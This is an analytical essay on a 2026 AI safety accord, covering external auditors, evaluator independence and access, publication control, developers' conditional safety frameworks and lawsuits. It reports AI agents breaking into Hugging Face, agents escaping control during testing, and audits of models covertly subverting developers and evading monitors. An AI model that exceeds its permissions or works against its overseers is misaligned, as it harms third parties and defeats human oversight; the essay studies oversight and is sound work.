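Suppose a developer wants to know whenever one of its agents enters a computer that it has no permission to use. Under the Accord, whose wording The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, four groups of people share the work:

1. Engineers run controls that watch the agents and raise an alarm.
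2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company fixes what they found.

The controls also have to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats during training and deployment. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that banks and public companies have long followed the principle that managers shouldn't be the only judges of their own controls.

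The Accord names no auditors and sets no technical standards for what they must test. Mondaq adds that the Accord sets no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and creates no certification process. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it also provides no common auditor or single testing method. Two signatories could therefore hire different firms to ask different questions and both report a successful audit. Under the four layers, only the board committee is guaranteed to see an auditor's report, so a company could comply without publishing any of it.

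### The dates set in December

On 3 December, officials met the signatories and set dates for parts of this work. The wording varies in strength, as reported by CNA (2026).

| Deadline | Step | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | The companies "agreed" |
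| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The companies "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | The companies "will aim" to do so |

A company breaks its pledge if it has no minimum standards on 1 February, but one whose board committee first meets in April can say that it aimed for January and missed. The weakest wording therefore applies to the committee that is supposed to make sure everyone else's findings lead to repairs. This may be because companies need time to find independent directors, but a firm date in March would have allowed for that.

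The deadlines also fall in an awkward order. The auditor arrives a month before the standards that it would presumably check the company against. The committee may review compliance with standards that are only days old, so its first meeting can hardly be more than a planning session.

The hiring deadline is easy to meet, because a company can sign a contract on December 31 and schedule the first visit for the summer. Anthropic and OpenAI had announced their evaluators before the December meeting. A deadline for the first audit report would have required companies to do more.

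### What the checker checks

The Accord asks the outsider to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If a developer designs an alarm to catch half of all unauthorised entries and it does, an auditor can truthfully report that the alarm works as intended, even though it misses the other half. A pledge should therefore state the result each control must achieve, or at least require the auditor to report the company's target next to the control's actual performance.

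"Auditor or evaluator" covers two jobs. An auditor usually compares what a company does with a stated rule, while an evaluator may investigate an open question, such as whether a model deceives its users. The White House's December statement seems to describe a third job, because it has the auditor "monitor model safety". This may be loose drafting, but agreeing to inspect controls does not commit a firm to vouching for a model's safety.

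OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, agreed on four specific claims for Apollo to examine, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from OpenAI's announcement. They concern "subversion", meaning that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while working inside the company.
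- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

These are good claims to check because evidence could refute them. One clear attempt by a model would disprove the third claim. Finding no attempt would support it only for the models and months that the company's records cover, so Apollo's report should state which those are.

Checking only specific claims also leaves gaps, and the company helped to choose those claims. In November METR published a review of a broader question, how fast Anthropic's AI development was speeding up. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."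 An auditor who only checked whether the alarms worked would not have found this. Drafters could give every signatory's auditor the same list of claims, so that the results are comparable, and reserve perhaps a quarter of the auditor's time for questions the auditor chooses.

### Who does the checking

Each developer has picked its own evaluators.

| Developer | Evaluator | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people assess risks, incidents and safety practices |
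| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report |
| Anthropic | Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture | Tests models, their alignment and their safeguards |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people examine the four claims about subversion for four months |
| OpenAI | Goodfire, which studies how models work internally | Helps to monitor and debug training |
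| OpenAI | METR | Looks for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward), with a second assessment of monitoring planned |
| OpenAI | Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory | Spends six weeks assessing OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Goodfire is the hardest of these to count as an outside check. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire declined when OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. A firm that turns down that much money may not be easy to influence, but it is still awkward for OpenAI to be assessed by a firm it reportedly tried to buy. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less reason to believe they are safe than a more independent check would.

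Developers can also influence which individuals do the checking. OpenAI has to approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Some screening is sensible, since an evaluator might steal from the developer or later work for a rival, but a developer could also use it to keep out a well-informed critic. A pledge could require the developer to explain each rejection to its board committee.

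Small teams can miss a lot even without interference. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, and Krell replied that those banks get whole teams of examiners and have had decades of practice. Krell sells security services, so he has some interest in bigger audits, but he is surely right that readers should ask which areas the six people had no time to examine.

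### Who pays

An evaluator that depends on a developer's money has a reason to go easy on that developer. Suppose an evaluation firm earns $10 million a year, $6 million of it from one developer. An honest but damaging report could cost the firm 60% of its income, and the firm can see that risk even if the developer never threatens it.

METR avoids this because, by its own account, it takes no payment for risk assessments, though developers give it access to their models and free tokens (the units of text in which developers measure and charge for use). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR is funded by donations from individuals, foundations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Transluce is also taking no fee from OpenAI, which will supply computing power, devices and desks. Neither organisation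 would lose income by publishing bad news, but either could lose access, and an evaluator of frontier models can do little without it.

Donations may not cover regular audits of every developer. Accenture is a much larger organisation, and Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, which is at least 20 times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic is paying for the work itself and acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better.

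Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI. If a large part of that work came to depend on Anthropic's products, Accenture would have a second reason to avoid offending its client. Tom's Hardware reports that critics of private auditors point to similar conflicts of interest in accounting and think only state regulation would solve the problem.

Six developers might each pay $20 million a year into a pooled fund that none of them controls, and the fund's managers would assign evaluators to companies. An evaluator that wrote a harsh report on one developer would then lose money only if several developers agreed to cut the budget. A pledge could reduce that risk by fixing contributions for three years at a time. Government money would make evaluators independent of the developers but expose them to politics, as the troubles of the American testing centre show.

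### What access the checker gets

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to The Indian Express, they spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had kept to their schedule, they would have based their conclusions on incomplete records.

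Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to the access that the two companies' leaders described in September. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture.

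Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. When such details are important, Anthropic generally tries to share them after an internal review. It encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. In return, the team does not share what it learns with other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

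METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations, and those in the second receive more information. Anthropic said it would consider moving SecureBio up from the first tier after its review. A developer can reasonably trust an evaluator more after working with it. But a pledge that allows tiers should limit how long an evaluator stays in the lowest one, because otherwise a company could keep all its evaluators there.

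OpenAI's terms, announced on 16 November, are narrower. Apollo will see relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for claims, models and periods that it has agreed with OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has promised not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to speak to, but can speak only to those OpenAI authorises.

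Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December and including the holidays. Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access. It can ask for more, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Every assurance pledge should include this duty to publish, because it adds almost no burden and makes it harder for a company to claim it was open after refusing access.

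The sharpest complaints have been about evaluators' access to staff. A company's records might show that a model passed a safety test, but only an engineer would think to mention that the company changed the model the following week. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots". She objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches the Apollo team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement would discourage most people from reporting anything awkward.

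OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI is right about the standards, but Altman promised "employee-like access" without waiting for one. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and he considers the partners credible, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

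OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, presented the assessments as support for the Accord, which asks only for independent assessments of a company's controls. Mowshowitz notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, and he reads this as an apparent retreat. A joint pledge can unintentionally allow such a retreat, because a company that has promised more on its own can point to the weaker joint text as the standard it has met. Drafters could guard against this by adding a sentence confirming that earlier, stronger promises still apply.

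### Who controls publication

In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two anonymous sources in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working for two developers at once.

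Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by newer firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and that it normally redacted confidential information. By 15 October, Anthropic had given up any veto over METR's findings. It can still require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. First-tier evaluators such as SecureBio still need Anthropic's approval to publish, which is hard to reconcile with what Amodei said in September.

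Anthropic let criticism through in METR's November report, but redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the company's acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. He added that this review was separate from the new embedded programme. His safety argument is plausible, since a report on dangerous acceleration shouldn't explain how to achieve it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from competitors, and an outside reader can't tell which reason mattered more.

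OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators have become more open since the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to review its internal monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Under the November terms, Apollo and Transluce may explain how redactions affected their conclusions. The Accord covers models in training as well as those on sale, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

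Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that managers ignored a warning about a model. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this or look for the warning in the records. If OpenAI declines and Apollo finds nothing in the records, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also prevents Apollo from publishing an employee's account of a verbal instruction without OpenAI's confirmation when that account is the only evidence.

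Evaluators can also soften a report even when no rule requires it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after comments from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A guaranteed right to return would reduce this pressure. So would having a neutral referee, accepted by both sides in advance, read the full report and rule on disputed redactions within, say, 30 days.

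### Who has to act on the findings

The Accord gives this job to the internal team and the board committee. At OpenAI, Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, including directly if talks with executives fail. This is a useful safeguard because a manager tempted to bury a finding knows that the directors will see it anyway, though it doesn't oblige the directors to act on it.

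After the summer pilot, OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. Although OpenAI may well have fixed everything, readers have only its word for it, which is the problem the outside check was supposed to solve.

A pledge could give the company 30 days to repair each fault or explain in writing to the board committee why it won't, after which the evaluator would return to check. The evaluator could publish how many faults remained open and for how long, without describing them. The public could then see whether the company acts on audit findings, while attackers would learn very little.

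Evaluators can also examine release decisions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. Transluce's report could show whether a test result has ever changed such a decision.

### The evaluators' own conditions

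On 18 September more than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The announced terms meet its five conditions to different degrees.

| Minimum condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, have no other significant business with the developer and keep full editorial control | METR takes no fee and needs no approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture and has to approve SecureBio's reports. | Transluce takes no fee. Apollo and Transluce reach their own conclusions. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. |
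| Several organisations with different expertise take part and can report disagreements | Three evaluators | Four evaluators |
| Evaluators are open about methods, terms and findings, can speak to the board, and face only narrow and time-limited redactions | Redactions fall in narrow categories, and METR can dispute them publicly | Evaluators can explain the effect of redactions. Transluce can reach a board committee but can't publish on internal-only models. |
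| Developers can't retaliate, and funding survives an unflattering report | Donors fund METR | Donors fund METR, and Transluce has no fee to lose |
| Access matches that of highly privileged staff, including private conversations | Close for METR, apart from privileged documents and model architecture | Not met. Apollo can speak only to approved staff, and Transluce denies that its access is employee-like. |

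The letter allows developers to withhold customers' sensitive data, so Anthropic's refusal to share such data doesn't count against the company. Of the arrangements announced so far, METR's at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the five conditions.

Some of the letter's signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so they have an interest in better terms for evaluators. That is no reason to dismiss the conditions, because several would also take business away from evaluators. For instance, a consultancy that sells other services to a developer could not serve as its embedded evaluator.

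The condition on retaliation protects evaluators but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them. Shortly before OpenAI announced its programme, it dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators, and Korbak called Altman's tweet about employee-like access "an awkward overpromise". The timing does not prove that OpenAI dismissed them for supporting outside checks, but current employees can't rule it out and may say less to evaluators as a result. A pledge should forbid punishing staff for honest answers to evaluators, and require an independent review if a company dismisses an evaluator's main contact during or soon after an assessment.

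### Levels of assurance

A six-week visit and a permanent on-site team with access to the company's systems can both satisfy the Accord's requirement for an independent assessment. To make such differences visible, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

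A developer might claim to keep a record of everything its agents do. An auditor near the bottom of the scale might spend three weeks reading the records the company provides, and would be unlikely to notice if the company had left out records from a day when something went wrong. An auditor at the top would need to collect the records all year, in a way that didn't depend on the company's honesty. The second audit would cost far more and intrude much further into the company's work, and it may require methods that nobody has yet developed for AI.

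Transluce's pilot ranks near the bottom of this scale because it is short and OpenAI selects much of the material. METR's access at Anthropic is deeper, but a determined company could probably still deceive six people. Both arrangements can still be useful, since most companies don't forge their records and a modest audit can catch carelessness, wishful thinking and faults that the staff have stopped noticing.

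The right audit level depends on who needs convincing. A low level may satisfy a customer who wants to know that a developer takes ordinary care. A rival deciding whether to delay its own model because the others have promised to delay theirs has far more to lose if one of them is lying, and would want a level close to the top. Drafters can't demand that by January, but they could require every signatory to pass an audit at the lowest level in 2027 and at the next level a year later. They could also require signatories to state the level whenever they tell the public that an outsider has checked their work.

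## Providing for breach, withdrawal and developers outside the pledge

The Accord has no rule for what happens if an outside auditor finds that a signatory has broken a commitment. It also has no rule for a company that withdraws, or for a signatory whose rivals never joined.

### Responding to a breach

Suppose six developers have promised to give outside testers 30 days with every new model before release. Dunmore, the invented developer that prefers to comply with minimal effort, gives them five days.

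The mildest response is publicity. The convener gives Dunmore two weeks to reply and then publishes what happened. The chance to reply matters because a false accusation would hurt an honest company and might discourage other developers from joining. Publicity is less effective when breaches are common, since Dunmore has little to be ashamed of if four of the other five members did the same.

Expulsion is a stronger signal, and Lenox's comparison of older schemes linked it to fewer bad applicants. But expulsion also releases Dunmore from every duty it was still performing, and a convener that needs a famous company's name may never use it. Suspension is often better because Dunmore keeps its duties but can't advertise its membership or vote on the rules until an auditor confirms that it has fixed the fault.

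The convener can also give members in good standing a benefit and withdraw it from any that lose that standing. A government could buy AI services only from members in good standing, or a bank could write the 30-day test into its contract with Dunmore, so that breaking the pledge also breaks the contract. Losing the benefit should hurt only the company, so warnings about new jailbreaks would be a poor choice, because cutting Dunmore off from them would mainly endanger its users.

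| Response | Signatory that breaks its word | Signatory that leaves | Rival that never signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Works if somebody detects the breach | Works, because the exit is public | Weak, since the rival promised nothing |
| Suspension or expulsion | Works if membership is valuable | No effect | No effect |
| Loss of a benefit | Works | Works | Works if the rival wants the benefit |
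| Conditional duty | Frees the others from a duty they would bear alone | The same | The same |
| Legal liability | Works best against false statements | Weak, unless a law sets the duty | Works only if a law sets the duty |

A pledge needs a rule for withdrawal. Without one, a developer that learns in March that its next model will fail a test can leave the pledge in April and release the model in May without breaking its word. The pledge could require six months' notice and keep its duties in force for any model whose training began before the notice period ended. A developer could still ignore these terms, but it would then be breaking its promise.

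A company can also leave a pledge by rewriting its own framework. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Conditional duties are the hardest of these options to write well. The companies have already written several into their own frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally had no such condition. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the early wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

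Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update so far. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has one column for what the company plans to do whatever others do, and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the measures in the second column that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

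What Anthropic plans to do itself can differ greatly from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could help a well-resourced team create a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as those it already uses for less dangerous models. Its industry recommendation would probably require security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat.

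Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the total risk depends on several developers, so if one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also, it said, lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

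The new version also added requirements for Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to set public safety goals, though it describes the goals as "not hard commitments". An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
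| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' protections, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table omits the most worrying situation, in which several developers are level and one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no significant lead and can't show that every competitor is careful, so neither promise to delay applies. The promises also don't apply when Anthropic is uncertain about its competitors, because both require good evidence about them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to know which situation it is in.

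The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic ties it to models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or to a doubling of the pace of AI progress that probably results from automated research. The two promises to delay bind Anthropic only once it decides that it has such a model or is close to one.

Anthropic partly addressed the missing situation in April, when it added that it may pause in other circumstances. The current wording is that it "would strongly consider pausing". This is better than saying nothing, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing.

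### The OpenAI and Google clauses

OpenAI has kept its safeguards as the default and written an exception. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, the company may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer develops or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. It first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must then meet three conditions:

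- It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements under certain conditions. Its reason is that a rival's unprotected model would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* shortened the clause to "we may adjust our requirements", followed by the conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to that line as soon as it appeared.

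When OpenAI's safety advisers decide whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, they consider the existing risk from other companies' models, among other factors. OpenAI has to acknowledge a change publicly only when it uses the formal exception, so the advisers could apply a weaker standard in an ordinary review without any announcement.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some protections for the industry as a whole and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. This approach was looser than OpenAI's, with no similar conditions attached.

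All three companies are right that one developer's restraint can achieve little when another is reckless, but this applies much more to misuse than to accidents. Under OpenAI's first condition, a rival's recklessness should therefore almost never justify weaker controls on OpenAI's own agents.

The main objection to letting companies relax safeguards when a rival lacks them is that each company can cite the others. If OpenAI lowers a safeguard because xAI lacks it, Google can point to OpenAI, and Anthropic can no longer conclude that all its competitors are careful. Safeguards have then weakened across the whole industry, though at most xAI has broken its own rules. A company looking for a weaker rival could already cite xAI or Mistral, which both got an F in the July 2026 AI Safety Index.

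Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and he asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on other developers, it could have written that from the start. The commenter considered the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one a massive change. Both criticisms seem fair, although Anthropic at least published the change and its reasons, when quietly ignoring the old promise would have drawn less attention.

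A company that is permitted to lower a safeguard may choose not to. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face attack and after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new monitoring carried a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI was accepting a substantial overhead that a careless rival could avoid, which is the situation its exception was written for.

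### Conditional cooperation and collective decline

Under a clause that makes cooperation conditional, a company promises to take an expensive measure if its rivals do. A clause that permits collective decline lets the company stop taking a measure if its rivals don't take it. The two are similar, since any conditional promise lapses when its condition fails, but they differ in what the company must still do after a rival defects.

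Suppose six developers are each scored from 0 to 100 on how well they prevent misuse. Five score 80, and then the sixth, Dunmore, releases an equally capable model that scores 30. If the other five all have an exception that requires them only to stay more protective than Dunmore, each can drop to 31. Each can also argue honestly that its own change adds little risk, because criminals will use Dunmore's model anyway.

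The problem gets worse if Dunmore then improves its safeguards to 80, because criminals will move to the five developers at 31. OpenAI's exception, for example, doesn't require a company to restore its safeguards when its rival's improve, so a temporary lapse by one developer could leave five others with permanently weaker safeguards.

A joint pledge can avoid this by dividing its duties into two parts. Part A would contain the duties that signatories keep whatever their rivals do, such as securing model weights, reporting incidents and a minimum level of protection against misuse. Part B would contain duties that are worth much less when only some developers perform them, such as delaying a release for two months. A clause on rivals might then read:

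> A signatory may suspend a duty in Part B, but never one in Part A, after the pledge's assessor confirms that a named developer has released a comparable model without the safeguard that duty requires. The signatory will announce the suspension on the day it begins. The suspension will end after 90 days, or as soon as the other developer adds the safeguard, unless the assessor renews it.

If Part A sets a minimum score of 60, the five developers' scores can fall from 80 to 60 but not to 31. Who judges whether a rival is careless matters as much as the minimum, because a company under commercial pressure will be quick to decide that its rival is.

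Under conditional cooperation, if every developer promises to be careful once all the others are, nobody has to go first. Anthropic's second commitment has this problem because it takes effect only with strong evidence about every relevant competitor. A joint pledge could help by setting one starting date for all developers and requiring comparable public audit reports. Those reports could supply the evidence that Anthropic says it will often lack, and so bring its commitment into force.

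### Liability for misleading statements

A voluntary pledge can have legal support even if no law mentions it. American consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive the public about their products, so a developer that falsely claimed to comply with the pledge could be breaking the law.

Suppose Dunmore advertises that "independent experts test every model for 30 days" when the experts get only five. A regulator could compare the statement with the testers' records. If Dunmore had written only that it was "committed to rigorous testing", the regulator would have much less to check. A promise about the future is also harder to challenge than a statement of fact, because Dunmore may have meant it at the time. This kind of liability therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely, unless the pledge obliges them to publish specific facts.

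The Federal Trade Commission is investigating possible deception of this kind. On 30 September 2026, the day after the six companies signed the Accord, it confirmed that it had opened an investigation over the summer into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. At the signing, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors but did not mention the Commission, as Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

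CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed both companies in mid-October over possible violations of consumer-protection law. According to an unnamed source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the Commission wants marketing material and documents on incidents and safeguards, and plans to seek testimony from top executives. The request for both marketing material and safety documents suggests that it may compare what the companies said with what they did. A subpoena is a request for evidence, not a finding that either company broke the law.

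### California's suit against OpenAI

California went further on 16 November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco after opening a formal investigation in September. He argues that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair and fraudulent business practices. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

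The complaint mixes facts that OpenAI accepts with claims that the state still has to prove.

| Point | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | OpenAI disclosed it, and outside investigators confirmed it |
| OpenAI did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers thought important | OpenAI has admitted it |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | California says that OpenAI admitted this to the state |
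| OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, and the attack was foreseeable | Allegation |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safety controls | Allegation |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's inquiry and discouraged staff from speaking up | Allegation |
| OpenAI's conduct was a public nuisance and broke the Unfair Competition Law | For the court to decide |

The figure of 80 is higher than any OpenAI has disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). It may cover very different events, from a brief unauthorised connection to an attack lasting days. California says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the events. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations.

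OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. The first part of this reply is a poor defence, since a company is still responsible for a fault that its rivals share. But OpenAI has identified a real problem for a joint pledge, because if one company is sued over shared faults, its rivals may learn to disclose less.

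In its suit against OpenAI, California alleges that the company assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), the suit is based on OpenAI's own conduct and claims, not on any breach of a joint pledge. It is still relevant to pledges because the Accord will lead all six signatories to make similar statements about their own controls, and each statement could become evidence in a later case.

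Private plaintiffs are using other laws. Duball describes a class action accusing OpenAI of breaking California's law against computer intrusion. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If that argument succeeds, developers will have a strong reason to contain their agents whether or not they have signed a pledge. At least one developer already treats liability as a serious business risk, since Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

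### A duty to follow one's own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, gives a company's own promises legal force. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish any material change with its reasons within 30 days. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls the act the first American law to regulate frontier developers, and reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire technical investigators to help enforce the state's AI laws.

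Companies have tended to keep their pledges separate from their frameworks under such a law, although copying a pledge's duties into the framework would make breaking the pledge illegal too. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it deals with the law's requirements in separate documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its official framework under California law. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

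A company can reasonably keep two documents, because the law uses its own definitions and the company may want to go beyond them. But the separation also lets the company choose which of its promises a regulator can enforce. An ambitious promise in the voluntary document may have no more legal force than it had before the law, except where it misleads the public.

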